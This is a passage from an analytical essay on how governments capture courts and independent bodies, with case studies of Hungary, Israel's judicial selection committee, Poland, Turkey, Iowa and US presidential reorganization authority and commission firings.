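A better example of the remaining method, direct support for government policy, comes from 2016. The government wanted to stop the EU from settling asylum seekers in Hungary but lacked the votes to amend the constitution. The court then introduced "constitutional identity", a concept new to Hungarian constitutional law, and said it could defend that identity against EU law. A government with two-thirds of parliament can override hostile judges by amending the constitution, as Fidesz did in 2013, so it can manage without a friendly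 court. Fidesz had no such majority between 2015 and 2018, so a friendly court was much more useful to it.

The extent of the government's control over the court is less certain than Szente's conclusion implies. Sobreira cites ratings from the V-Dem Institute, which scores countries' democracies from 0 to 1. Hungary's overall score fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2024, but its score for judicial constraints on the executive fell only from 0.9 to 0.62. Sobreira says this could mean either that the government's control is incomplete or that the court no longer interferes enough to need further restraint. The judicial score covers the judiciary as a whole, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

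### The media regulator

The government moved faster against the independent authorities, whose members had weaker legal protection. Before 2010, separate bodies regulated broadcasting and telecommunications. Each party in parliament nominated members to the broadcasting board for four-year terms. In the summer of 2010, parliament merged the two bodies into a National Media and Infocommunications Authority, arguing that the two industries were converging. Parliament also ended the board members' terms early.

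Orbán appointed Annamária Szalai, a former Fidesz member of parliament, to lead the new authority for nine years. In October parliament elected Szalai and four others to nine-year terms on the authority's Media Council, which awards broadcasting licences. Nominations again followed the parties' shares of parliament, and the governing parties nominated all five members. Parliament weakened the constitution's safeguards against media monopolies in the same period, as Sobreira notes.

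When a president left early, the successor received a new nine-year term. Mónika Karas became president after Szalai died in 2013. Karas resigned in the autumn of 2021 with almost a year left, which let the government install a successor for another nine years before the 2022 election. The ruling on the US Civil Rights Commission prevents this manoeuvre by counting each term from the end of the last one. Earlier in 2021, Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, went off the air after the council refused to renew its licence.

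The European Commission objected to the media laws in early 2011, and within weeks parliament softened some of the laws' rules on content and on foreign broadcasters. The Media Council's membership did not change. At the time, EU law had few rules on who should sit on a media regulator.

### The central bank

Hungary's Monetary Council, which sets interest rates, had seven members: the governor of the central bank, two deputies and four outsiders. Governor András Simor, in office since 2007, could nominate two of the outsiders until December 2010, when parliament gave all four nominations to one of its own committees. The four outsiders' terms ended in early 2011, so parliament replaced all four that March without dismissing anybody. In August 2012 the new members outvoted Simor and the deputies four to three and began to cut interest rates.

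The government would have needed years to get the same result if those four terms had been staggered. Because they ended close together and the power to fill them had changed hands, the government already had its majority when parliament added seats. A December 2011 law allowed a third deputy governor and up to nine council members, and took the choice of deputies away from the governor. Parliament also prepared to merge the bank with the financial supervisor under a new head, which would have made Simor a deputy.

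That month, the European Central Bank warned that the government could use changes to the governing bodies of Hungary's central bank to influence its decisions. On January 17, 2012, the European Commission opened legal proceedings against Hungary over the central bank, the retirement of judges and the data-protection authority. Hungary was seeking a loan from the EU and the International Monetary Fund at the time, and in July 2012 parliament amended the central bank law to meet the main objections.

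The government lost little by this concession. Simor's term expired in March 2013, and Orbán's economy minister, György Matolcsy, succeeded him as governor. The merger with the financial supervisor went ahead that October with Matolcsy in charge of the whole institution, so no sitting governor had to be demoted.

### The Fiscal Council

The Fiscal Council was set up after a 2008 law to publish independent forecasts and estimate what new laws would cost. The president of the republic, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office each nominated one of its three members, and parliament elected them for nine years. In the autumn of 2010 the council criticised the government's budget plans. Parliament then withdrew almost all of the council's funding, closed its office of economists at the end of the year and ended the members' terms. The government complained that the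 office was expensive.

The rebuilt council also had three members, but two of them now held their seats by virtue of being governor of the central bank and head of the State Audit Office. The president of the republic appoints the third, who chairs the council, for six years. Whoever chooses the holders of those two offices therefore controls the council without appointing anyone to it directly. A former Fidesz member of parliament already headed the State Audit Office, so when Matolcsy became governor of the central bank, Fidesz allies held both seats.

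From 2012 the new constitution required this council's consent to the budget while state debt remained above half of national output, although the council now had far less capacity to analyse a budget. The Venice Commission pointed out that an earlier majority's appointees could then veto a new majority's budget, its main means of carrying out its programme. The commission hoped that Hungary would interpret the power narrowly. A veto could lead to early elections, because the president may dissolve a parliament that has not passed a budget by the end of March.

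### The data-protection commissioner

In 2008, Parliament elected András Jóri to a six-year term as data-protection commissioner, one of four specialised ombudsmen. The new constitution replaced the four with a single commissioner for fundamental rights and gave data protection to a separate authority. Jóri's office ceased to exist at the end of 2011, almost three years before his term was due to end. The new authority opened the next day under Attila Péterfalvi, whom the president of the republic had appointed for nine years on Orbán's nomination.

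The government argued that Jóri's job no longer existed because it had replaced an ombudsman who mostly made recommendations with an authority that could impose fines. In June 2011 the Venice Commission had already accepted that countries may organise such offices as they like, but warned Hungary not to use transitional provisions to end the terms of people already in office. It also asked whether renaming the Supreme Court would remove its president, András Baka, from his post, which it did. The European Commission took the data-protection case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against Hungary in 2014.

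### How the safeguards came to protect the appointees

The government adapted its method to each institution. It removed no constitutional judges, and accepted nearly three years without a majority on the court and a series of rulings against it. At the central bank, it waited a few months for terms to expire. It reconstituted the media, fiscal and data-protection bodies, which gave it control within weeks or months but cut short the terms of the people in office. Ending those terms early also gave the European Commission a legal case. EU law protects the independence of data-protection authorities and central banks, but it had no rule on the number of judges on a national constitutional court. The most important change, to the court's size, therefore led to opinions but no lawsuit.

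Once the new members were in place, rules designed to protect independence shielded them from early removal. A judge who took office in September 2011 could sit until 2023, through three general elections. Members of the Media Council could stay until 2019, and choosing their successors required a two-thirds vote. An opposition that won an ordinary majority in 2014 could not have replaced any of them early.

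It could not have rewritten the statutes either, because Hungary regulates many institutions through cardinal laws, which need the support of two-thirds of the members present. The new constitution refers to such laws more than fifty times, which the Venice Commission thought far too many. The Commission accepted cardinal laws for courts and parliamentary procedure, but said that extending them to pensions, taxes and family policy let one majority cement its preferences and left less to be decided in later elections.

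Gergely Gulyás, a Fidesz member of parliament, answered that the number of areas under cardinal laws was falling, from 28 to 26. The same three Hungarian groups replied in *The case of the Hungarian Government with the Venice Commission* (2011) that they objected to which areas the laws covered, not how many. Gulyás had a point, since Hungary had long used such laws, as France and Austria do. But a two-thirds rule forces parties to compromise only when none of them holds two-thirds of the seats. In 2010 one side could pass the laws alone and fill the posts they created, and later governments would need the same majority to change those laws.

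The court's old nomination rule was a better safeguard than the two-thirds vote because it gave small parties a say however the election went. But the two-thirds majority needed to elect a judge was also enough to change the nomination rule, add seats to the court and take away its powers, so Fidesz could do all of these once it had that majority. The same threshold applied to its opponents. After the change of government in 2026, parliament amended the constitution again, and a bill from the Hungarian Government (2026) sets out how the judges will once more elect their own president.

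## How do governments change the bodies that select judges?

Hungary's new majority took over the nomination of constitutional judges in July 2010, before it added any seats to the court. Many countries assign nominations to a standing body, such as a judicial council or nominating commission. A government that wants different judges can change that body's membership without changing the court's size.

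Changing the body that selects judges takes longer to shift a court's majority than adding seats, which can do so as soon as the new judges arrive. New selectors can't affect the court's membership until a judge leaves. As with staggered terms, the wait depends on whose seats become vacant first. On a court of fifteen with one retirement a year, a government with four allies would need four years to reach a majority if only non-allies retired, and eight if its allies all retired first.

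Replacing the selectors gives a government longer-lasting influence than adding seats to a court. A government fills the new seats once, and a later government can fill them again as they fall vacant, but loyal selectors keep choosing judges for as long as they control the body. Even if a later parliament restores the old selectors, the judges already appointed stay until they retire. Selectors who also handle promotions can influence sitting judges much sooner than they can replace them, because judges who want promotion have a reason to care what the selectors think.

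Changing the selectors usually attracts less attention than enlarging a court, because few voters know who sits on the committee that nominates judges. In Israel, however, a plan to change the selection committee helped bring hundreds of thousands of people into the streets in 2023, and the government had to drop it. A milder version became law in 2025.

### Who could block whom in Israel

Israel's Judicial Selection Committee appoints the judges of every court in the country. Under the rules that applied until the autumn of 2026, it had nine members: three Supreme Court justices, two representatives of the Israel Bar Association, two government ministers and two members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The justice minister chaired it. By tradition, one of the Knesset members came from the governing coalition and one from the opposition, so the coalition had three votes and the judges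 and lawyers together had five.

In Israel, a simple majority of the selection committee was enough to appoint lower-court judges, so the judges and lawyers on it could make an appointment without any politician's support. The same was true for the Supreme Court until 2008, when the Knesset raised the requirement to seven votes. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel’s Renewed Judicial Overhaul*, that change was meant to encourage consensus and give politicians more say, after the court had asserted in 1995 that it could strike down laws.

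Appointments needed seven of nine votes, so any three members voting together could stop one. The three coalition members and the three justices could therefore block each other's candidates. To appoint anyone, the two groups needed each other and one more vote. The two Bar representatives could block a candidate if the opposition's Knesset member joined them.

The rules on who sits on Israel's judicial selection committee had little legal protection. They are in Basic Law: The Judiciary, one of the Basic Laws that Israel has instead of a single written constitution. The Knesset can amend most Basic Laws by an ordinary majority, so a coalition that could not get its candidates through the committee could change the committee with the votes it already had.

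### The 2023 plan and the 2025 amendment

Israel's justice minister, Yariv Levin, announced his plan on January 4, 2023, a week after Benjamin Netanyahu formed his sixth government. It would have given the coalition immediate control of appointments to every court. The bill passed its first reading on February 21 by 63 votes to 47, according to Israel Hayom's *Judicial reform bills pass first Knesset vote* (2023). Globes' *Passed on first reading* said the bill would give the coalition a built-in majority on the committee that selects judges. Israel Diaries' *Law for selection of judges in Israel Part 2(a)* describes one of several versions of the bill, in which the committee has eleven members: three judges, three ministers, three Knesset members from the coalition and two from the opposition.

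The government froze the plan after mass protests, doubts inside the coalition and warnings from legal experts. Levin returned to the subject on January 9, 2025, with Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar, a former justice minister with a more moderate record on the courts. The Knesset passed their version on March 27, 2025, by 67 votes to 1. Ynetnews' *Israel passes controversial judicial reform bill, opposition boycotts vote* reported that the opposition boycotted the vote and that Mickey Levy of the centrist party Yesh Atid cast the only vote against.

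| | Old rules | Eleven-member version, 2023 | 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bar Association | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coalition side | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Opposition side | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coalition's margin | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Start | – | At once | Next Knesset |

Israel's 2025 amendment kept the Judicial Selection Committee at nine members but replaced the Bar's two representatives with two lawyers qualified to sit on the Supreme Court. Coalition members of the Knesset choose one and opposition members choose the other. The coalition gains a seat but not a majority, which is the main difference from the 2023 proposal.

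The voting rules changed more than the membership. A Supreme Court appointment now takes five votes instead of seven, and the five must include at least one member from the coalition side and one from the opposition side, but need not include a judge. The four coalition members can still block an appointment by voting together, and now the two opposition members can too. The three justices no longer can, because the other six members can outvote them. The coalition needs the vote of only one opposition member, so it can appoint a justice whom the other rejects.

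Appointments to lower courts still require five votes, but these must now include at least one judge, one coalition member and one opposition member. Each of the three groups can therefore block a candidate if it is united, and the judges no longer form a majority with the Bar.

The amendment also has a procedure for deadlocks, which the committee can use once in each Knesset's term if two Supreme Court seats stay empty for a long time (a year in the January 2025 draft). Each side submits a list of candidates, and the committee's other members choose from it. If they don't choose in time, the side that wrote the list can eventually choose instead. A side that refuses every compromise can therefore get a justice of its choice, although its opponents get one as well. Justice Yael Willner asked at a later hearing whether this would encourage both sides to wait.

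The 2025 amendment was to take effect only when the next Knesset began its term. The coalition could not know whether it would still be in office then, and the Israel Democracy Institute noted that most polls in early 2025 showed it losing. This is good evidence that the law was not designed purely for the coalition's immediate benefit. Delayed start dates can also be a general safeguard against packing. But this delay gave the coalition a reason to leave seats empty until the new rules took effect.

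### The arguments over political selection

Supporters of the amendment objected mainly to judges choosing their own colleagues. Simcha Rothman, who chaired the Knesset's constitution committee, argued that "no authority should appoint itself", according to AFSI's *Rothman Announces Crucial Step*. Supporters also complained that the Bar's representatives usually voted with the judges and that this had made the bench ideologically uniform, according to JNS's *Knesset votes to reform Judicial Selection Committee*.

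This complaint fits the lower courts better than the Supreme Court. The judges and the Bar could fill lower courts by themselves. On the Supreme Court, the justices could block an appointment but could not make one without at least one coalition vote. The coalition could also block an appointment but not make one alone. Yet the amendment removes the judges' veto over Supreme Court appointments and leaves them one over lower court appointments.

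According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the court case, the Knesset gave several reasons for removing the Bar from the committee. It said that lawyers who appear before judges have a conflict of interest when they vote on those judges' promotion, that the Bar had become involved in national politics, and that the authorities had once suspected one of its representatives of advancing appointments in return for a bribe. The justices asked how replacing these lawyers with other lawyers would solve the conflict of interest. The Knesset answered that the Bar's representatives were especially exposed because practising lawyers elected them. The Bar argued that it held nationwide information about judges' professionalism and conduct, which was important when the committee considered promotions. The Knesset said the Bar could share that information without having a vote.

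The Knesset defended the amendment by telling the court that the justices' role in selecting their successors had already damaged public confidence in the judiciary. Even if the professional standard of appointees fell, it argued, lawmakers could decide that greater trust and a more diverse bench mattered more. It did not concede that standards would fall, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing*. The government added that considering a candidate's worldview was not the same as demanding loyalty.

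The petitioners predicted that politicised appointments would reduce trust, but nobody can test either forecast until the new committee has worked for some years. Other countries show that a court can survive open political selection. In Germany, political parties choose the Constitutional Court's judges. Hungary's old nomination rule required parties to agree on candidates, and it protected the court better than the rules that replaced it. In that respect the 2025 amendment is much less dangerous than the 2023 plan, because a coalition needs at least one opposition vote to fill the Supreme Court.

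The objection about promotions is harder to answer. Most lower-court judges want promotion, and under the new rules a judge who offends either main political camp may never get it. Justice Alex Stein asked whether an ambitious district judge would have to "find favor in the eyes of politicians". The Israel Democracy Institute, whose scholars campaigned against the amendment, made the same point and expected the two sides to trade appointments, each accepting the other's candidate in return for its own. Such trades would favor reliable partisans over judges whom both sides could tolerate. The old system had a similar problem because judges had to please senior colleagues and the Bar, but those groups had no laws of their own to defend in court.

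Without the opposition's agreement, the coalition also passed a rule requiring the two sides to agree. i24NEWS's *Knesset passes controversial judicial reform, alters selection committee* reported that Levin said the opposition had ignored his invitations to negotiate. Sa'ar said the text drew on a compromise that President Isaac Herzog had proposed. The opposition's leaders promised the same day to repeal the rule.

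### Leaving seats empty

While the Knesset argued about the committee, Levin used his position as the committee's chair to block appointments to the Supreme Court. Between late 2022 and early 2025 the committee appointed 168 judges to lower courts but none to the Supreme Court. Levin insisted on two candidates who had helped design the 2023 plan, and the six members outside the coalition rejected both. By early 2025 three seats were empty. All three departing justices had belonged to the court's liberal camp, so the court became more conservative without any new appointments. Václav Klaus had similarly left seats on the Czech Constitutional Court empty by nominating nobody.

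Electing the court's president took only five votes, so Levin could not veto the choice. The post has gone to the longest-serving justice without exception since 1948. Isaac Amit, a liberal, was next in line, but Levin wanted the conservative Yosef Elron. When Esther Hayut retired as president in October 2023, Levin declined to put the choice of her successor on the committee's agenda, and acting presidents ran the court for fifteen months.

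On September 8, 2024, the High Court of Justice, which is the Supreme Court sitting to hear petitions against the state, ordered Levin to start the process within fourteen days. He invited opponents of both candidates to address the committee, which prolonged the process. In December the court ordered a vote by January 16, 2025, then allowed ten more days after newspapers published allegations about Amit's property and conduct. The committee met on January 26. Levin and the other two coalition members stayed away, and the remaining members elected Amit five to none, with Amit not voting.

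Levin then refused to recognise the result. He did not sign the appointment order or publish it in the official gazette, and later argued that Amit's appointment was invalid without those steps. He also claimed that too few members had attended. Yet he had signed the appointment of the deputy president, Noam Sohlberg, whom the committee elected at the same meeting. In June 2026 three justices ruled unanimously that the signature was a formality, that Amit had been president since taking his oath and that Levin must work with him on appointments that needed them both. Levin replied that he would work with the court's president "when there is one," according to Sharon's *In scathing rebuke, High Court rules Levin must cooperate with Court President*.

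By then the committee had not met to choose judges for about sixteen months, because Levin would not convene it unless its members broadly agreed on the candidates beforehand. The Beersheba district court was five judges short, and the Haifa district court was three short. On May 31, 2026, the High Court ruled that a minister could not leave the committee idle indefinitely because of disagreement, and ordered Levin to take the steps needed to fill the district court vacancies. Levin called the ruling unlawful, but the committee met on June 28 and July 1. Herzog hosted the swearing-in of 62 judges and 17 senior registrars on September 15, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Seventy-nine judicial appointees to be sworn in after lengthy selection freeze*.

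The High Court expressly declined to order Levin to fill the vacancies on the Supreme Court, where four of the fifteen seats were by then empty. Although a court can order a committee to meet and enforce a choice that a simple majority is ready to make, it cannot force seven members to agree. The 2008 rule had given both camps a veto to make them compromise, but a camp content with empty seats had no need to.

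### The High Court hearing and the attempted repeal

All eleven sitting justices heard the petitions against the 2025 amendment on June 21, 2026. To strike it down, they would have to find that an amendment to a Basic Law was unconstitutional. The court had done this once, in January 2024, when it annulled an amendment that stopped judges from reviewing whether government decisions were reasonable. The petitioners and Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara argued that the new amendment did comparable damage to judicial independence.

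Amit told the parties not to judge the amendment by its first two or three years. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul*, he predicted that within a year of the election the committee could choose two justices, one known to everyone as the coalition's and the other as the opposition's. In fifteen years, he said, only political actors would have selected the judges on the bench. Justice Dafna Barak-Erez thought the law was already having an effect. She asked why anyone would appoint Supreme Court justices now, with new rules a few months away.

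In written arguments a month later, the Knesset replied that the court should ask only whether the new committee destroyed the core of Israel's democratic identity, not whether the old one was better. It called warnings of paralysis speculation about a system that had not started. The Movement for Quality Government, one of the petitioners, answered that these arguments added nothing to what the Knesset had said at the hearing.

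The Knesset's test is a reasonable limit on judges deciding a case about their own influence. It also shows why a slow change is hard to challenge. In the first years a court can rely only on predictions, and by the time it has evidence, the new selectors will have chosen many of the judges who hear the case.

Israel held an election on October 27, 2026, before the court acted. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the Knesset's 120 seats and its opponents won 67, including 19 for the Arab parties. Most party leaders refused to govern with the Arab parties, so no new government emerged and Netanyahu stayed on as caretaker. But his bloc's 67 opponents could still vote together. They replaced the speaker on November 17, which gave them much more control over the agenda, and began repealing the previous government's judicial laws the next day.

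The bill to restore the old committee passed its preliminary reading on November 18, by 67 to 47 according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws* and by 63 to 47 according to Baruch's *Judicial reform laws headed for repeal* (2026). It passed its first reading on November 30, by 60 to 4 according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading* and by 60 to 43 according to Israel National News' *Knesset passes bill reversing changes to Judicial Selection Committee* (2026). The 4 is probably a misprint, since 47 members had opposed the same bill twelve days earlier.

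The repeal bill is not yet law. It has gone back to a special committee and must still pass second and third readings. The High Court had not announced a ruling on the amendment by early December 2026. The new Knesset's term has begun, so the 2025 rules now apply, and the repeal bill's explanatory notes also treat them as in force. Levin is still justice minister in the caretaker government.

Levin called the repeal corrupt because it would bring the Bar's representatives back. If the repeal's sponsors formed the next government, their coalition would have three seats on the committee instead of the four it would have under the 2025 amendment. On the other hand, Netanyahu's bloc regards the Bar as an opponent, and the justices would recover their veto. The bill would also restore the seven-vote rule, which would let any three members block appointments to the Supreme Court's four vacant seats.

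### Judicial councils in Poland and Turkey

Poland's Law and Justice government changed who elects most members of the National Council of the Judiciary. The council proposes candidates for almost every judicial post in Poland, and the president appoints them. Fifteen of its 25 members must be judges. The constitution does not say outright who elects those fifteen, and until 2018 other judges did. A law of December 2017 gave the choice to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Politicians had previously held or filled eight seats (the justice minister's, one for the president's appointee and six for members of parliament). After the change they held or filled 23.

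The law also ended the sitting judges' terms on the council early, which led to the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Grzęda v. Poland* (2022). The Sejm elected all fifteen replacements in March 2018 to a single joint term of four years. Poland therefore had new selectors within three months, much sooner than if it had waited for members' terms to expire. The courts changed more slowly, but within about six years the council had put forward well over two thousand of the country's roughly ten thousand judges.

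These judges have outlasted the government that changed the council. Law and Justice lost power in December 2023, and in 2024 the new majority passed a bill to let judges elect the fifteen members again. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, sent the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it. The council's second joint term ran to May 2026, and the 2017 law gave the next choice to the Sejm elected in 2023. A joint term lets whichever parliamentary majority is in power when it ends choose all fifteen members at once. Judges keep their posts until they retire, so the old council's appointees stay on under a new one, and Poles have disputed since 2018 whether those appointments are valid.

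Turkey's government enlarged and later shrank the council that appoints, promotes and disciplines judges and prosecutors. Before 2010, its seven members were the justice minister, the ministry's top civil servant and five people whom the president appointed from lists drawn up by the two highest courts. A constitutional referendum in September 2010 raised the number to 22 and let rank-and-file judges and prosecutors elect ten of them. This made the council much more representative on paper, and the Venice Commission called it an improvement, but candidates whom the ministry was thought to favour won all ten seats in the first election.

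The 2010 enlargement had diluted the high courts' influence on the council. The second change, in the April 2017 referendum, cut the council to thirteen members and abolished the seats that judges elected. The minister and the top civil servant kept their seats, the president appointed four members and parliament elected seven. The same referendum allowed the president to lead a political party, so one person could now appoint four members and lead the party with the most votes in parliament's choice of the other seven. As in Poland, the existing members left before their terms ended.

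All three countries also have a rule for when selectors cannot agree, and these rules strongly affect whether they bargain. Poland's law requires a three-fifths vote in the Sejm but allows an absolute majority if that fails, so a government with a majority loses nothing by refusing to compromise. Turkey's parliament requires a two-thirds vote, then three-fifths, and if both fail it draws lots between the two leading candidates. A minority whose candidate reaches the last two has an even chance of winning, which gives the majority some reason to make a deal. Israel's procedure gives each side a justice. Spain, whose parliament also elects the judges on its judicial council, requires three-fifths and has no fallback, and its parties did not agree on a new council from 2018 until 2024.

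### One seat in Iowa

Iowa made a much smaller change. When a seat on the state's Supreme Court falls vacant, a nominating commission sends the governor three names, and the governor must appoint one of them. Before the change, the governor appointed eight of the commission's seventeen members, the state's lawyers elected eight, and the longest-serving justice other than the chief justice was the chair, so neither the governor's appointees nor the members elected by lawyers had a majority.

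In 2019, Republican legislators in Iowa first proposed letting legislative leaders, instead of the bar, choose the eight lawyers on the state's judicial nominating commission. Lawyers strongly opposed the bill, and it stalled. On the last day of the session, the legislators added a narrower change to a budget bill, replacing the justice on the commission with a ninth member appointed by the governor. Governor Kim Reynolds signed it in May.

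The governor's appointees on the commission went from eight of seventeen to nine, which turned a one-seat minority into a one-seat majority. The governing party's position on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal shifted by the same margin in 2017. No judge lost a post on the court, and its size stayed at seven. The legislature did not have to amend the state constitution, which sets out the commission's composition but allows it to be changed by law.

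Iowa's lawyers still elect eight members, who can argue for their candidates and persuade individual appointees. The nine appointees also may not vote together, since they serve staggered six-year terms and more than one governor may have appointed them. But a governor whose party stays in office long enough to appoint all nine can expect a sympathetic majority to draw up every list of three candidates.

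## Can a US president absorb or abolish an independent commission?

In Iowa, as in most of the earlier cases, a legislature rewrote the rules. A US president can't do that alone, because independent commissions exist by act of Congress. Abolishing one, merging it or moving it into a department requires another act, which usually needs sixty votes in the Senate to end a filibuster. For much of the twentieth century, though, Congress gave presidents an easier way to make such changes.

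This reorganization authority existed on and off between 1932 and 1984. The president sent Congress a plan, and under most versions it took effect after a waiting period, typically sixty days, unless Congress voted against it. Presidents submitted more than a hundred plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025). Many were minor, but one created the Environmental Protection Agency.

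### Why the default mattered

Most bills die because nobody acts on them, as when a committee chair doesn't schedule a hearing or the Senate's leaders have other priorities. Under reorganization authority, the president's plan took effect if Congress didn't act, so its opponents had to find the time and votes to stop it. The number of votes they needed and the protection for independent commissions varied from one statute to the next.

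| Statute | What stopped a plan | Independent commissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | A vote by either house | A plan could move one into a department but not abolish it |
| 1933 | A new law | A plan could abolish one |
| 1939 | Votes by both houses | Congress exempted 21 named agencies |
| 1945 | Votes by both houses | Congress exempted 11 agencies wholly or partly |
| 1949 | A vote by either house | No exemptions |
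| 1977 | A vote by either house | A plan could not abolish or merge them |
| 1984 | Inaction by either house | As in 1977 |

The 1933 version gave the president the most freedom. He could veto a law that blocked a plan, so opponents could need two-thirds of both houses to stop it. The 1949 version was much stricter, but until 1957 a house needed a majority of its full membership to block a plan, so an absence in effect counted as a vote for the plan.

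Under the 1945 act, Congress could stop a reorganization plan only if both houses voted against it. Harry Truman submitted seven plans under the act. The House voted against six, but the Senate joined it on only three, so the other four took effect. The 2012 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* noted that a one-house veto might have stopped six of the seven. Its figures for 1939 to 1980 add up to 115 plans, of which Congress stopped 22.

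That success rate probably overstates the power of the default, because presidents tended not to submit plans they expected to lose. Jimmy Carter dropped a plan for a Department of Natural Resources after Congress objected. The default also did not help a president when a hostile chamber could reject plans on its own. Herbert Hoover sent Congress eleven reorganization orders in December 1932, a month after losing reelection, and the House rejected all of them in January.

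### What happened to commissions

Franklin Roosevelt used the 1933 law to abolish the United States Shipping Board, an independent regulator, and gave its work to the Commerce Department. The same year he fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that the president could not dismiss such commissioners without cause. His authority to reorganize agencies under the 1933 law had also expired by then, so Roosevelt could no longer use either method to control a commission.

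In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked for a permanent power to create or abolish any agency without Congress's approval. The request reached Congress in the same session as his plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, and one senator called the two bills parts of a single scheme. The House sent the reorganization bill back to committee in 1938. Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) includes a quoted suggestion by Rexford Tugwell, who had advised Roosevelt, that the Humphrey ruling may have been the motive for the court plan.

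The milder act of 1939 exempted 21 agencies, including the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but not the Civil Aeronautics Authority. In 1940 Roosevelt proposed moving the Authority into the Commerce Department. Representative Walter Judd later recalled that the House voted against the plan by about four to one. The plan took effect anyway because the Senate did not object. Judd complained that an independent, partly judicial agency had come under the control of a political appointee.

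Congress tried a different protection in 1945. A reorganization plan could still put some commissions under a cabinet secretary, but it could not reduce their independence in deciding cases and writing rules. However, the same clause allowed a plan to abolish those functions altogether.

In the Reorganization Act of 1949, Congress gave up exempting agencies from the president's reorganization plans in return for letting either house veto a plan. Truman used the act in 1950 to abolish the Maritime Commission and move its work to the Commerce Department. He also sent Congress plans to give commission chairs control over staff, spending and the distribution of work. Commissioners would keep their votes, but the plans mattered because the president usually chooses the chair. Congress rejected the plans for the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the National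 Labor Relations Board, and let those for the FTC and the SEC take effect.

The change at the FTC still helps presidents. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump named a new chair, although Democrats held three of the commission's five seats.

Congress was also wary of letting fewer people decide. During John F. Kennedy's presidency, it rejected plans that would have let three commissions, including the SEC, delegate their functions to a single member, a smaller group of members or an employee. Choosing who handled a case would then have mattered more than controlling a majority of the full commission.

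The 1977 act finally barred plans from abolishing independent agencies, merging them with each other, or ending any enforcement function or any statutory programme. All ten of Carter's plans under the act took effect, but he could not use them to get rid of a commission.

### How the authority lapsed

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president. The resolutions that Congress used to reject plans failed this test because they never went to the president, and most needed approval from only one house.

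After the ruling ended the veto, a president's plans would have taken effect unless Congress passed a law against them, as in 1933. In 1984 Congress reversed this default, so a plan would take effect only if both houses passed a joint resolution of approval and the president signed it. Congress kept the fast procedure, which limited committee time, debate and amendments, and ratified all the earlier plans in case anyone challenged them.

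No president has used the 1984 version of the reorganisation authority. The Senate adjourned for the year the day after Congress passed it, and it expired on December 31. Ronald Reagan, George W. Bush and Barack Obama all asked Congress to renew the authority. Obama wanted to merge six trade and business agencies, but Senator Susan Collins replied that Congress had recently carried out two large reorganisations itself, including the creation of the Department of Homeland Security. In 2004 the House passed a permanent version for intelligence agencies, but House and Senate negotiators removed it.

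### The Reorganizing Government Act

The latest attempt is a Republican bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*. It would revive the 1984 statute and delete the paragraph that protects independent regulatory agencies, so a president's reorganization plan could abolish a commission, merge two commissions or move one into a department. It would also delete the ban on ending enforcement functions and statutory programmes. A plan could not increase the total number of federal workers or total spending.

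The bill still requires both houses to approve a plan, so it would not restore the default that helped Roosevelt and Truman. But its limit on debate would prevent a filibuster, so a president whose party had bare majorities in both houses could abolish a commission that the Senate's sixty-vote rule now protects. Senators saw this risk in 2018, when a committee amended a similar bill to require approval by three-fifths of the Senate unless at least five members of each party sponsored the plan. The 2025 bill has no such condition.

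The House oversight committee approved the bill in March 2025 and formally reported it on January 27, 2026. It does not appear to have received a floor vote. The revived authority would end on December 31, 2026, so even if the bill passed now, Trump would have less than four weeks to submit a plan. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

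### What a president can do without the authority

Agencies can agree to do work for one another. Since 2025 the Education Department has used such agreements to have the Labor Department and other agencies run many of its programmes, while it keeps legal responsibility for them. Lawmakers from both parties resisted the department's reorganisation in summer 2026 (Heckman, 2026, *Education reorganization faces bipartisan pushback, as lawmakers push to disclose price tag*). A department spokesperson called it "downright malpractice" to reject the changes before they could show results. A commission could hand over inspections or paperwork in the same way, but it would have to consent, and an agreement can't transfer the commissioners' votes. This route works best for a president who already controls the commission.

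Presidents can also cut a commission's staff, leave its seats empty or ask Congress to merge it into another agency. Trump has tried all three at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which sets safety standards for household goods and oversees recalls. The CPSC has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to one party. Democrats held three seats when Trump took office.

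In 2025 the administration asked Congress to dissolve the Consumer Product Safety Commission and move its work into the health department, under an official who would answer to the health secretary. That would have removed the staggered terms, the party cap and the need for a vote among commissioners. Congress did not approve the merger, and the commission remains a separate agency.

Trump gained control much sooner by firing commissioners. According to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026), the three Democrats voted in May 2025 to bar representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, from the headquarters, where the representatives were due to fire some of the staff. Trump fired all three Democrats that month. Two Republicans remained, so his margin went from −1 to +2 without any change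 to the statute.

A federal judge briefly reinstated the three fired members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). On September 22, 2026, an appeals court ruled that the Constitution gave Trump the power to remove them (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026). The judge closed the case on November 30.

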